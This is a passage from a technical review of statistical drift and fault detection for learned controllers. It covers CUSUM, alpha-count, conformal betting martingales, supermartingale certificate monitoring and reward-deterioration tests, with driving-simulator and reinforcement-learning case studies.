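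Instead of waiting to see whether a change persists, a monitor can require several tests to agree. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (Weiß, Hosahalli Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that runs three different drift tests on the computer services behind an automated parking system and raises an alarm only when all three agree. Two of the tests must also find a change in at least 40% of the measured features. This approach suits the system because the alarm only advises an operator to retrain a model, and a brief delay does little harm. However, the monitor will miss a change confined to a few features, no matter how large it is.

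### Intermittent faults

A loose camera connector is a lasting fault whose symptoms come and go. If it raises the score for three steps, lets it fall for one, and repeats, four high scores in a row will almost never occur. The persistence rule with k = 4 then raises no alarm, even though the camera fails three-quarters of the time. The five-of-eight rule detects the fault at the sixth step.

When the gaps between errors are longer, a test has to take account of older results. Chiaradonna, Di Giandomenico and Grandoni developed alpha-count for this purpose. In its usual form, it keeps a count that rises by one at each faulty result and shrinks by a fixed proportion at each correct one. It flags the component when the count reaches a threshold. With a shrinkage of 10% and a threshold of 5, it would flag the loose connector at the seventh step. A component with one isolated error in every 50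 results would never come close to the threshold.

Chiaradonna, Di Giandomenico and Grandoni (1997), in *Discriminating fault rate and persistency to improve fault treatment*, evaluate the mechanism by how long it takes to identify a faulty component and how often it flags a healthy one. Their later *Threshold-based mechanisms to discriminate transient from intermittent faults* (2000) adds that the mechanism's settings can be tuned to the rate of transient faults and the pattern of intermittent ones. This tuning requires knowing those patterns in advance. Because the mechanism counts each error as separate evidence, two seconds of low sun would push the count over the threshold in five steps.

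### Accumulation with slack

CUSUM also retains evidence of a disturbance through a brief return to normal. In the version from the theory of detection delay, with a slack of 0.5 and a threshold of 9.7, a disturbance of two standard deviations adds 1.5 to the sum at each step. Ignoring noise, a disturbance of five steps brings the sum to 7.5 and raises no alarm, while one of seven steps brings it to 10.5 and raises one. In general, a disturbance raises no alarm if its excess over the slack, multiplied by its duration, stays below the threshold.

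Noise makes this boundary much less sharp. The next table uses rough calculations for independent Gaussian scores to compare CUSUM with a rule that raises an alarm after four scores in a row above 1.645, the level that 5% of normal scores exceed.

| Length of a disturbance of two standard deviations | Chance of a CUSUM alarm | Chance of four in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4% | 3% |
| 5 steps | 33% | 24% |
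| 7 steps | 75% | 35% |
| 10 steps | 97% | 51% |
| Mean delay if the change lasts | 7 steps | 14 steps |

The persistence rule ignores more of the disturbances, but only because it is slower to detect everything. It takes about 300 steps on average to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation, compared with 20 for CUSUM, so it is a poor choice when the fault may be mild.

Making CUSUM tolerate longer bursts also slows detection. With the threshold raised to about 32, only about 5% of two-second bursts of one standard deviation would cause an alarm, but the mean delay in detecting a lasting shift of the same size rises from 20 steps to about 64. This delay is longer than the burst, as it must be given the limit on early discrimination. A lasting shift of two standard deviations still takes only about 22 steps to detect, so raising the threshold slows detection of severe faults much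 less than a long timer does.

CUSUM can miss intermittent faults. If the connector raises the score by two standard deviations for five steps at a time, each bout adds 7.5 to the sum, and each normal step in between subtracts 0.5. With gaps of 10 steps, the alarm comes during the second bout. With gaps of 15 steps or more, the sum returns to zero before each new bout, and only noise can carry it over the threshold. A lower slack would make the sum fall more slowly between bouts, but it would also let harmless bursts add up.

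### Changes of limited duration

A third approach is to include the passing change in the statistical model. Most research on transient changes is about detecting a brief event before it ends, which is the opposite of a drift monitor's aim, but some of the results also apply to drift monitoring.

Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2022), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, derive three familiar tests that differ in what is known about how long the change lasts. If nothing is known, maximum likelihood leads to ordinary CUSUM. If an upper limit on the duration is known, it leads to a CUSUM that looks back only that far. If the duration itself is known, it leads to a moving sum over a window of that length. According to *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021), the last two perform equally well in the limit of very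 rare false alarms, if the windowed CUSUM uses a suitable variable threshold. A strictly optimal test exists, but it assumes that the change has the same chance of ending at every step. Low sun between buildings doesn't fit this assumption, because its duration depends on the spacing of the buildings and the speed of the car.

Sokolov and colleagues also object to average run length as a measure of false alarms. A rule that gives no alarm for 100,000 steps and then alarms almost continuously has an average run length above 100,000. They prefer to limit the probability of a false alarm in any stretch of m steps, given that none has occurred before. For CUSUM with independent scores, the two measures are nearly equivalent, and an average run length of 100,000 steps means a 51% chance of a false alarm in any hour. Reducing that chance to 1% requires an average run length of about 7.2 million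 steps, which adds only eight or nine steps to the detection delay for a shift of one standard deviation. The objection matters more on real roads, because if false alarms cluster on bright evenings, the average can look acceptable even when a driver gets an unbearable number of them in one hour.

*Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (Tajer and Heydari, 2026) builds the time budget into the model by counting an alarm as a success if it falls within a set number of steps after the onset, and as a miss if it comes later. When only the first step counts, the best rule compares each score with a fixed level. For longer windows, the best rule by the paper's average measure of success adds up the likelihood ratios for every possible onset within the window and compares the total with a boundary that depends on the latest scores.

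A fixed boundary is nearly as good once the window is longer than about log(γ)/D, the same quantity as in Lorden's bound. For a run length of 100,000 steps, this quantity is 23 steps for a shift of one standard deviation and 6 for a shift of two. If the time budget is much shorter than this, even the best test will usually detect the change too late. As with CUSUM, the exact guarantees require independent scores from known distributions.

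### Modelling the harmless change

For a drift monitor, the more useful question is how to ignore a known kind of harmless change. Lau and Tay (2019), in *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change*, give the example of a motor bearing that may be idle or active. Switching it on and a fault in it both change the vibration, but only the fault should raise an alarm. They need four distributions: idle and healthy (f), active and healthy (fₙ), idle and faulty (g), and active and faulty (gₙ).

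At every step, Lau and Tay compare two explanations of the recent data. The first is that the bearing has been faulty throughout the stretch in question. The second is the best explanation without a fault, in which the motor may have been switched on at any moment or not at all. Evidence for a fault accumulates only if the fault explains the data better than every harmless history. A more obvious method is to run one CUSUM that watches for the switch and others that watch for the fault, but then any mistake about the switch carries over to everything that follows. In Lau and Tay's method, a threshold of b guarantees an average run length of at least (e^b)/2, no matter when the motor is switched on, so 100,000 steps require b = 12.2.

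The worst-case mean delay is at most about b/I for large b, where I is the smallest of four Kullback–Leibler divergences, each measured from a faulty distribution to a healthy one. In one simulation, the harmless change shifts the mean by two units and the fault multiplies the variance by ten. These changes are quite different, so I is 3.3 and the formula gives a delay of about four steps. In another, the harmless change doubles the variance and the fault raises the mean by half a unit. I is then only 0.0625, and the delay rises to about 200 steps, compared with about 92 if the harmless change could never happen. Over 4,096 simulated signals of the second kind, their test had a shorter average delay than the two-stage method and a moving sum when false alarms were rare.

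If the fault looks exactly like the harmless change, I is zero and the formula sets no limit on the delay. Lau and Tay exclude such cases by assuming that g is not too similar to fₙ. This is the same limit described at the beginning, but it is harder to overcome here because the harmless change is permanent, so waiting longer does not help distinguish it from a fault.

That permanence also makes the method awkward for low sun, since the model has no history in which the motor is switched on and then off again. An engineer could add such histories, with a maximum duration taken from calibration runs. A burst that outlasted the maximum would then count as evidence of a fault. Lau and Tay's proofs don't cover this extension, and it would fail on any harmless disturbance the engineer hadn't thought of.

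### Ignoring small changes

Some lasting changes are too small to matter. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, Heinrichs (2023) notes that with enough data a test will detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 94.99%, which is too small to justify retraining. His test for "relevant" changes raises an alarm only if the estimated mean differs from its baseline by more than a tolerance Δ plus a margin for noise. He proves that if the mean changes smoothly, the probability of any false alarm over a fixed horizon stays below a chosen level as the number of observations per period grows.

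In his simulations with constant quality, a t-test repeated without correction gave a false alarm in about 80% of runs, while the stricter version of his test did so in fewer than 5%. It also worked when he violated the smoothness assumption with an abrupt drop.

CUSUM's slack provides only a weak tolerance of this kind. With slack 0.5 and threshold 9.65, a lasting shift of 0.4 standard deviations raises an alarm after about 280 steps on average, or 14 seconds. To tolerate a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation and keep the run length at 100,000 steps, the slack has to rise to 0.75, which increases the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 20 steps to about 35.

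This seems an acceptable trade-off when normal conditions vary from one road to the next. But tolerating small changes does not help with large changes that are brief. For example, low sun that raises the score by a full standard deviation is a relevant change for as long as it lasts.

### What correlation does to the delay

Most of these calculations assume independent scores, and feedback makes that unlikely for a controller. A common model of the dependence is the first-order autoregressive process, in which each score keeps a fraction φ of the previous one and adds fresh noise:

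x_t = φx_{t−1} + e_t

When φ = 0.9, the score stays above or below its mean for perhaps half a second at a time, and each of these stretches resembles a small burst.

The quantity that measures the effect on a lasting shift is the long-run variance, which Heinrichs uses to set his margin. It is the ordinary variance plus the covariances between a score and all earlier and later ones. For the autoregressive process it equals the ordinary variance multiplied by

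(1 + φ) / (1 − φ)

which is 19 when φ is 0.9. Each new score then carries one-nineteenth as much information about a lasting shift, and the average of 400 scores is about as reliable as the average of 21 independent ones.

For a shift of one standard deviation, D falls from 0.5 to 0.026. Lorden's formula then gives a delay of about 440 steps instead of 23, and Siegmund's more accurate approximation gives about 260 instead of 20. Detecting the change therefore takes about 13 seconds, compared with one second if the scores were independent. No test can avoid this delay, because the data don't contain the information needed to detect the change sooner.

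If an engineer ignored the correlation, the CUSUM with slack 0.5 and threshold 9.65 would still respond to a fault within a second or two, but it would be useless because its false alarms would come seconds apart instead of 83 minutes apart.

### Three remedies

Whitening removes the predictable part of each score. The engineer estimates φ from calibration runs and feeds the residual, x_t − φx_{t−1}, to CUSUM. If the estimate is right, the residuals are independent and the usual thresholds apply. With φ = 0.9, a lasting shift of one standard deviation raises the first residual by 2.3 residual standard deviations, but each later one by only 0.23. The delay is long because, after the first step, CUSUM has to detect this very small shift.

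Whitening is also sensitive to errors in φ. If φ is really 0.9 but the engineer uses 0.8, the long-run variance of the residuals is still 3.8 times their ordinary variance. By a rough calculation, a CUSUM designed for 100,000 steps between false alarms would then raise one about every 300 steps. Overestimating φ makes false alarms rarer but detection slower than it needs to be.

Block resampling leaves the scores alone and adjusts the threshold. The engineer cuts the calibration runs into blocks, joins randomly chosen blocks into long artificial runs, and raises the threshold until false alarms are rare enough. Each block preserves the dependence inside it, so no formula for the dependence is necessary. (Resampling whole episodes avoids the artificial joins altogether.)

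Blocks that are too short can lead to a large underestimate of the long-run variance. Heinrichs estimates this variance by comparing the sums of neighbouring blocks, with a block length proportional to the cube root of the number of observations, or about 10 steps for 1,000 scores. For φ = 0.9, such blocks would give an average estimate of about 3.5 when the true value is 19, whereas blocks of 100 steps would give about 16. Short blocks did little harm in his own simulations because the correlation between neighbouring scores was at most 0.4. Resampling also cannot reproduce a disturbance that never occurred during calibration, so a thousand hours of artificial driving generated from one hour of recordings would include only the weather recorded in that hour.

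The remaining option is to build the dependence into the likelihood ratio, so that the monitor calculates how probable each score is given the ones before it. Lau and Tay cite earlier proofs that CUSUM stays optimal for certain processes of this type, including some autoregressive ones. A richer model could handle both correlation and harmless bursts by using hidden states for normal driving, glare and a fault, each with its own typical duration. It would need enough recorded glare to estimate how long glare lasts. If the longest spell in the calibration runs was three seconds, the first ten-second spell on the road would probably set off the alarm.

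## Tests with a proven limit on false alarms, tried on driving and control tasks

CUSUM keeps false alarms to a chosen rate only if engineers know how normal scores are distributed, and a small error in their estimate can shorten the average run length fivefold. Conformal calibration needs no such estimate because it uses only the rank of a new score among the scores from calibration runs. With n calibration scores, the p-value of a new score is

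p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

With 999 calibration scores, a new score has a p-value of 0.01 if nine of them equal or exceed it, and 0.001, the lowest possible, if none do. If the new score comes from the same conditions as the others, every rank is equally likely, so a p-value of 0.01 or lower occurs 1% of the time whatever the distribution. A badly chosen scoring method makes changes harder to detect but doesn't cause extra false alarms.

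At 20 steps a second, though, normal running produces such a p-value every five seconds on average, so the monitor has to combine p-values from many steps.

### Betting on small p-values

A betting martingale does this by multiplication. The monitor starts with evidence of 1 and after every step multiplies it by

e · p^(e−1)

where e is a fixed number between 0 and 1 (not the base of natural logarithms). Small p-values increase the evidence and large ones reduce it. If p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the factor averages exactly 1, so each step resembles a fair bet. A martingale is a sequence with this property, in which the expected next value always equals the present one. In a supermartingale, the expected next value may also be lower.

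Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a martingale or supermartingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative has a probability of at most 1/C of ever reaching C. A threshold of 100 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 1%, however long the run lasts. This guarantee is stronger than an average run length, because a CUSUM with an average run length of 100,000 steps will eventually give a false alarm, while at least 99% of these betting monitors never will.

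With e = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√p:

| p-value | Factor |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.8 |
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

Three p-values of 0.01 in a row raise the evidence to 125, which passes the threshold of 100. A single p-value of 0.01 raises it only to 5. Ordinary p-values then shrink it by a typical factor of 0.82 per step, which brings it back to 1 in about eight steps. An isolated low p-value therefore doesn't trigger an alarm, but two seconds of low sun could trigger one at the third step.

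### The cost of a quiet hour

The factor averages 1 only because of rare large gains, so in most normal runs the evidence steadily shrinks. After 100 normal steps, it has typically fallen to about four billionths, and an alarm then requires 15 p-values of 0.01 instead of 3. After an hour of normal driving, an alarm requires more than 8,600, or over seven minutes of continuous extreme scores.

Averaging the evidence over all values of e between 0 and 1 helps, because values close to 1 correspond to very small bets, which lose very little. By a rough calculation, this mixture needs 12 extreme values after 100 normal steps and about 320 (16 seconds' worth) after an hour.

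A more thorough repair is to restart the bet continually, much as Page did with Wald's test. Statisticians call the resulting tests e-detectors. One version opens a new bet of 1 at every step and adds up all the bets so far:

R_t = (R_{t−1} + 1) × factor at step t

In normal running, R grows by an average of one per step, so it takes at least 100,000 steps on average to reach a threshold of 100,000. With that threshold, six or seven p-values of 0.01 in a row raise an alarm after a quiet period of any length. However, the guarantee now covers only the average number of steps before a false alarm, and the 1% limit for the whole run no longer applies.

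Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, keep the lifetime limit on false alarms by reserving some of the initial evidence for later. In several of their experiments, the monitor starts a new process every 256 observations and gives successive processes 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on of the initial evidence. The sum of the processes is still a supermartingale, so Ville's inequality still applies. If the conformal bet with e = 0.5 used this schedule, a process started after an hour would begin with about 1/80,000 of the original evidence. It would need between 10 and about 40 extreme values to raise an alarm, depending on when the change came relative to the most recent start.

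### Exchangeability

The conformal guarantee requires exchangeability, which Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) define in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* as every ordering of the data being equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition. Shuffling the frames of a drive would make the car jump from place to place, so successive steps of a run are not exchangeable.

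Suppose that each normal score lasts for three steps before it changes. The bet with e = 0.5 then multiplies the evidence by the same factor three times, so any p-value below 0.0116 raises the evidence above 100. The chance of a false alarm in the first three steps is therefore 1.2%, which already exceeds the test's 1% limit for the whole run.

Even with independent scores, the proof fails if the monitor compares every new score with the same calibration set, because a quirk of that set affects all the p-values. In the exact version, the monitor ranks each score among all earlier ones, including those from the current run. After a lasting change, however, the faulty scores gradually become part of the baseline.

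### Emergency braking in the rain

*Real‐time out‐of‐distribution detection in cyber‐physical systems with learning‐enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022, Vanderbilt University) applies these ideas to camera images in CARLA, a driving simulator. In the main experiment, a car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approaches a stopped car about 100 metres ahead. One network estimates the distance from the camera image. A second, trained by reinforcement learning, uses the distance and speed to control the brakes 20 times a second. The distance network was trained only on images with light rain, from 0 to 20 on the simulator's scale of 100. The rain affected the images but not tyre grip.

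Both of their scores measure how unusual an image is, so the scores can reveal a problem before the braking changes. The first comes from a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so the reconstruction error serves as the score. The second comes from a deep support vector data description (SVDD) network, which learns to map normal images close to a single point. The score is an image's distance from that point. They trained both networks on 8,160 images and calibrated them on another 2,040.

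For the autoencoder, the researchers generate several reconstructions of each image, calculate a p-value for each one, combine the p-values with the mixture bet, and feed the logarithm of the result to a CUSUM. For SVDD, they apply the mixture bet to a sliding window of the last 10 to 20 images and compare the result with a threshold. Because the window contains only recent images, a long run of normal images before a change does not delay detection.

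They simulated 200 runs. In 108, the rain rose but stayed within the training range. In the other 92, it rose above 20, and they measured the detection delay from that moment. Every version in the table detected all 92.

| Score and number of p-values combined | False alarms in 108 normal runs | Mean delay in frames |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, 10 | 0 | 18.7 |
| Autoencoder with saliency map, 10 | 0 | 23.4 |
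| SVDD, 20, lower threshold | 1 | 12.0 |
| SVDD, 20, higher threshold | 0 | 13.3 |
| SVDD with saliency map, 20, higher threshold | 0 | 14.3 |

A saliency map gives more weight to the parts of the image that most affect the distance estimate. In one normal run, a speed-limit sign raised the autoencoder's score because the network reconstructed it poorly, and the map reduced this effect. The map also delays the alarm, partly because rain just above 20 hardly changes the distance estimate. According to the paper's text, the delay is below one second for every method, but with the saliency map the autoencoder took up to 24 frames, or 1.2 seconds.

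A delay of 13.3 frames lasts two-thirds of a second, and at its initial speed the car would travel about 18 metres in that time. In one run where the distance estimate was wrong by almost 9 metres, the car hit the one in front. The researchers stopped each simulation at the alarm, so the experiment doesn't show how many collisions a warning would have prevented.

The false-alarm figures are weaker evidence than they appear. A normal run lasts about seven seconds, so 108 runs total less than 13 minutes of driving. With no false alarms in that time, the true rate could be as high as one every four minutes or so (at 95% confidence). Cai and Koutsoukos also chose the thresholds by searching for settings that gave few false alarms and a short delay, and they don't describe using separate runs for that search.

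Ville's inequality does not apply to these results either. The p-values from several reconstructions of one image are not independent or uniform, as Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge, and neither are those from successive images. This seems to matter, because the normal runs produced two false alarms in roughly 15,000 windows. With a window of 15 images and a threshold of 13 on the logarithmic scale, a valid martingale would exceed the threshold in at most one window in 440,000. The rain is a likely cause. The calibration images sample every level from 0 to 20, but the rain in a single run may stay near 20, which produces a series of small p-values even though every image is within the training range.

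Each check also had to finish within a 50-millisecond step. Comparing each image with its nearest neighbours in the training set took about two seconds, while the SVDD monitor took under three milliseconds. The autoencoder took 31 milliseconds with 10 reconstructions and 65 with 20, so the larger setting would have been too slow on the hardware used.

### Painted lines and an end-to-end controller

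The second simulated task used a single network, trained on 14 hours of human driving, that turns camera images directly into steering, acceleration and braking. Cai and Koutsoukos tested whether the same monitors could detect black lines that an attacker had painted on the road to steer the car off course at a right-hand corner.

Cai and Koutsoukos ran 105 attacks, and the monitors raised an alarm in every one. The car crashed in 69 of them. In the other 36, the alarms were correct in that the road looked unusual, but the car did not crash. They give no average delay or false-alarm rate for this task, and a monitor that always sounded an alarm would also have detected every attack. The p-values were also coarse because there were only 127 calibration images.

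They also tried the monitors on recordings from a real car. A network trained on cloudy motorway driving predicted changes of heading, and the test recordings came from a sunny residential area. In 50 normal and 50 changed sequences of 20 seconds each, there were no false alarms and at most one miss at any setting. The average delay was 10 to 16 frames, or 1.4 to 2.3 seconds at seven frames a second. However, the recordings involve no feedback, and a change from motorway to residential streets is much more obvious than a slow fault.

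### Errors of a trajectory predictor

*Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) applies the classical CUSUM test to the prediction errors of a network that forecasts where nearby vehicles will go. The network gives information to a planner but is not itself a controller, and in tests on recorded traffic a bad forecast cannot affect what happens next.

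The score is the distance between the forecast and the path the other vehicle then takes, so the monitor cannot calculate it until the vehicle has driven that path. The forecasts covered 6, 12 or 25 frames, depending on the dataset, and this wait adds to CUSUM's own delay.

Guo and colleagues randomly chose 2,500 scenes from each of three public datasets. To create a change, they slightly altered one frame of a vehicle's past positions so that it was still physically plausible but misled the predictor. Errors before and after the change each fitted a mixture of two Gaussians, and CUSUM used the ratio between these mixtures.

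They also tested CUSUM with less knowledge of the error distributions. For one predictor and dataset, replacing the distribution after the change with a single Gaussian lowered the average evidence per error from 0.203 to 0.162. By Lorden's bound on detection delay, with an average run length of 100,000, this would increase the delay from about 57 errors to 71. When they approximated the distribution of normal errors as well, the CUSUM sum fell by an average of only 0.046 per error in normal running. This satisfies their condition for a correct test, but CUSUM's usual limit on false alarms no longer applies.

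Another version of CUSUM assumes only that the errors will rise by at least a set amount. When the true rise was 2.5, it worked with an assumed rise of 1 but failed with 5 or 10. With Gaussian errors, the test subtracts a slack of half the assumed rise at each step, so an assumed rise of 5 gives a slack of 2.5, which exactly cancels the true rise.

The paper claims that CUSUM detected changes 95% faster than two classical methods, a chi-square test and a z-score, with few false alarms. The z-score measures how far the latest error is from a moving average. It is a weak baseline here because a lasting rise in error soon raises the average and no longer looks unusual.

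### Monitoring a safety certificate

The test that Giacobbe and colleagues published in October 2026 doesn't require exchangeability. It starts from a supermartingale certificate, a function of the system's state that mathematicians use to prove that a controller will reach its target or avoid danger with a given probability. The central condition is that the function's expected value changes by no more than an allowed amount at each step:

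expected next value − present value ≤ allowed change

The allowed change is usually negative, so the value has to fall on average. The proof relies on a model of the world, so if the real system behaves differently, for example because a motor has weakened, the proof no longer covers it and the condition may fail.

Their example is a robot that starts 10 units from its target. At each step it moves 0.01 closer with probability 3/4 or slips back by the same distance with probability 1/4. The certificate is the distance to the target, which should fall by an average of 0.005 per step. If the robot reaches a slope where the slip probability is 0.3125, its average progress falls to 0.00375 per step. It then no longer meets the condition, though it will still reach the target. An alarm therefore means that the proof no longer holds, but the controller may still work.

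A single slip proves nothing because the certificate allows for slips, so the monitor converts each step into a score W. It subtracts the allowed change from the observed one and divides by a bound that keeps W at −1 or above. In the example, a slip scores 0.75 and a forward step −0.25, which average to zero or less if the certificate is valid. The monitor then chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1 and multiplies its evidence by

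1 + λW

With a stake of one-third, a slip multiplies the evidence by 1.25 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.917. The condition concerns the expected change given the current state, so correlation and feedback between steps do not invalidate it. At a threshold of 20, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This guarantee requires a certificate, accurate readings of the state and a known limit on how far the certificate's value can fall in one step.

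On the slope, the evidence grows by only 1% per step on average even with the best possible stake, so it takes about 300 steps to reach 20. As with CUSUM, halving a small violation roughly quadruples the delay. The next table gives results for three control systems without neural networks. In these tests, the monitor set its stakes mainly from past scores in similar states, and each setting had 50 runs of up to 32,768 observations.

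| System and fault | Mean score during violations | Share of steps in violation | Runs with an alarm | Median delay (observations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% loss of heating | 0.015 | 25% | 50 | 3,043 |
| Building, 12% loss of heating | 0.031 | 38% | 50 | 732 |
| Water tanks, inflow bursts at 35% of steps | 0.006 | 6% | 0 | not reached |
| Water tanks, inflow bursts at 45% of steps | 0.006 | 11% | 34 | 28,507 |
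| Linear controller, 5% loss of feedback | 0.010 | 100% | 16 | not reached |
| Linear controller, 20% loss of feedback | 0.038 | 100% | 50 | 2,264 |

The two rows for the linear controller fit this rule well. The mean score with a 5% loss is a quarter of the mean score with a 20% loss, so the delay should be about 16 times as long, or 36,000 observations. The runs were shorter than this, and the monitor detected the fault in only 16 of the 50 runs.

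Old data can add to the delay. In one set of simulations, the system comfortably met its condition for up to 8,192 observations before starting to violate it. A monitor that bases its stake on the average of all past scores doesn't bet until that average becomes positive, which takes about 3,300 more observations when the violation starts after 8,192. Over the whole set, this monitor's median delay was 3,204 observations, compared with 575 for a version that gives more weight to recent scores.

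Giacobbe and colleagues ran their tests on 16 pairs of learned neural controllers and certificates from earlier research. The tasks included avoiding collisions and balancing a pendulum, and the disturbances included sensor offsets, random torque and a biased actuator. When the test checked whether the certificate's value was rising on average, the version that compares similar states raised an alarm in 43% of disturbed runs, while the other two versions did so in about 11%. When the test required the value to fall at a set rate, all three versions raised alarms in 72% to 81% of runs.

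These are alarm rates, which differ from detection rates because some of the disturbed runs may never have violated the certificate. The researchers also slowed each system's motion to one-twentieth of its original speed to get longer runs, of up to 20,480 observations. At the original speed, many of these runs might have ended before the monitor had enough evidence. At 20 observations a second, a delay of 3,000 observations is two and a half minutes, so this method seems better suited to checking whether a proof still holds than to stopping a car.

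### Testing run by run

Exchangeability is much easier to justify for whole runs than for the steps within a run. Luo and colleagues treat each complete run, such as one aircraft taxiing to a runway, as a single data point. If conditions are stable and the runs don't affect each other, every ordering of the runs should be equally likely, even if the steps within each run depend strongly on one another.

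The test takes one earlier run and one new run and uses a neural network to guess which is more recent. If nothing has changed, the network is right half the time, however it was trained. Each correct guess multiplies the evidence by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54, which average to 1. The test raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 100, so Ville's inequality limits the chance of any false alarm to 1%. The paper uses Doob's closely related inequality.

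Even if the network is always right after a change, the evidence takes 13 runs to pass 100. An alarm takes about 26 runs if the network is right 80% of the time, and about 58 if it is right 70% of the time. Luo and colleagues report that their method detected gradual degradation up to 11 times as fast as a baseline, in a flight simulator and on a free-floating robot, and that it warned before failure in every experiment with a shift. They say it is not intended to trigger an intervention during a run, because a single unusual run could be a rare event under unchanged conditions.

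A delay of 13 runs may be acceptable for a fleet whose cameras wear out slowly, but not for a car whose lens clouds over suddenly. Harmless differences between earlier and later runs can also trigger an alarm. If a fleet starts every day at dawn, the light will differ between morning and afternoon runs, and the network can learn to recognise that difference. Calibration runs would need to cover the whole day, in mixed order, before an alarm could be taken as evidence of wear.

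Researchers can also use whole runs to calibrate alarms raised during a run, as they do with time-varying conformal bands on robots. The false-alarm limit then applies to the run as a whole.

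## Simulated agents with a known time of change

Unlike a road test, a simulation gives an exact detection delay, because the experimenter sets when the fault begins. It also lets the experimenter run the same simulation twice from the same random seed, once with the fault and once without, and attribute any difference to the fault.

Most controllers in these studies are agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Their tasks are standard ones, such as holding a pendulum upright, making a two-dimensional simulated cheetah run, or landing a spacecraft. Each attempt at a task, called an episode, typically lasts 200 to 1,000 steps, and then the simulator starts another from a similar position.

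### Rewards within a run

Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, used the reward itself as the score and looked for a fall in it. They recorded 10,000 runs of a trained agent in the HalfCheetah running task, each 1,000 steps long. The variance of the reward kept changing throughout each run. Rewards hundreds of steps apart were still correlated, and the strength of the correlation depended on where in the run they fell. A single autoregressive coefficient therefore cannot describe these rewards.

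In Pendulum, the reward variance at some steps was up to 100,000 times the variance at others. This is probably because the agent starts from a random position, swings the pendulum up and then holds it there, so early rewards differ a lot between runs while late rewards differ very little.

The pattern of rewards within a run is stable from one run to the next as long as nothing has changed, so Greenberg and Mannor treat the T rewards of a run as one observation with T components. They estimate its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ from recorded runs. The mean has one entry per step, and Σ contains the variance of each step's reward and the covariance between each pair of steps.

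### Weighting each step by its reliability

Suppose that the rewards are Gaussian and a fault lowers every one of them by the same amount ε. The log-likelihood ratio for a run x is then

log[f1(x) / f0(x)] = −ε 1ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) − (ε²/2) 1ᵀΣ⁻¹1

where the bold-looking 1 in 1ᵀ and at the end is a column of T ones. The last term does not depend on the data, and ε only scales the first, so all the evidence is in one number:

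s = 1ᵀΣ⁻¹x

A low s indicates deterioration. No test with the same false-alarm probability has a higher chance of detecting the fault, whatever the size of ε. In effect, s is a weighted sum of the rewards. If the steps are independent, each reward's weight is one divided by its variance.

Take a run of two independent steps with variances 1 and 100. The weights are 1 and 0.01. If a fault lowers both rewards by 1, the plain sum falls by 2, but its standard deviation is √101, or about 10, so the fall is only 0.2 standard deviations. The weighted sum falls by 1.01 and has a standard deviation of 1.005, so the same fault moves it by a full standard deviation. Greenberg and Mannor define the gain as

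G² = (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)(1ᵀΣ1) / T²

which here is 1.01 × 101 / 4, or about 25.5. The plain average needs 25.5 times as many runs to be equally reliable. With a 5% chance of a false alarm, the weighted sum would need about 11 runs to catch this fault 95% of the time, and the plain average about 273.

Correlation can increase the gain. If the two steps have a correlation of 0.5, the weights become 1.27 and −0.05 and G² rises to about 34. The noisy step now has a negative weight because the test uses it to estimate and subtract the noise that both steps share.

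The first step alone, which the fault shifts by a full standard deviation, also works better than the plain sum of both steps. Greenberg and Mannor saw the same effect in HalfCheetah, where later steps are noisier. In some scenarios, the ordinary tests did better with the first 100 steps of a run than with one or even ten complete runs.

Real rewards are not Gaussian, so the optimality proof does not strictly apply. A second theorem, which does not assume Gaussian rewards, shows that over many runs the weighted sum is at least as powerful as the plain average. It still assumes that the fault lowers every reward equally. For faults that affect only part of a run, the paper proposes a variant that sums only the lowest entries of Σ⁻¹(x − μ) (90% of them in the experiments).

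### Setting the threshold from whole runs

In HalfCheetah, the monitor runs two tests 40 times per run, one on the last 5 runs' worth of rewards and one on the last 50. Over 50 runs, this gives 4,000 chances of a false alarm.

To set the threshold, a program draws whole runs at random from the recordings and joins them into a long artificial sequence. It applies all the tests to that sequence and keeps the lowest p-value. After many repetitions, it chooses the threshold so that only 5% of the artificial sequences have a lowest p-value below it. This is block resampling with whole runs as the blocks, so joins occur only at the ends of real runs.

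The thresholds worked in all three tasks. In new runs without a fault, every test gave false alarms in close to 5% of test periods. A test period was 50 runs in HalfCheetah, 30 in Pendulum, and 30 in Humanoid, in which a simulated person has to walk without falling.

Recording the runs takes the most time. At 20 steps a second, 10,000 HalfCheetah runs would take almost six days, but Greenberg and Mannor report reasonable results with 300 runs, which would take about four hours. They also averaged the rewards over blocks of 25 steps, which reduces Σ from 1,000 rows to 40 and makes it much easier to estimate.

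### What the weighted test caught and missed

The agents faced changes such as stronger gravity, a different body mass, noise, and a higher control cost (the penalty subtracted from the reward for large actions). In 100% of trials, the new tests detected every increase in control cost in all three tasks and the noise added in Pendulum, usually within a few runs. CUSUM, the plain average and Hotelling's test (a standard test for any change in the mean of several variables) detected few of these changes. In Pendulum, the plain average missed even a tripling of the control cost.

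These are the most favourable scenarios for the weighted test. The HalfCheetah agent's weights are fixed, so a higher control cost changes its reward but not how it runs. The experiment therefore shows that the test can detect a change in scoring, not that it can detect drift in behaviour. A few HalfCheetah runs also amount to several thousand steps, which would take minutes at 20 steps a second.

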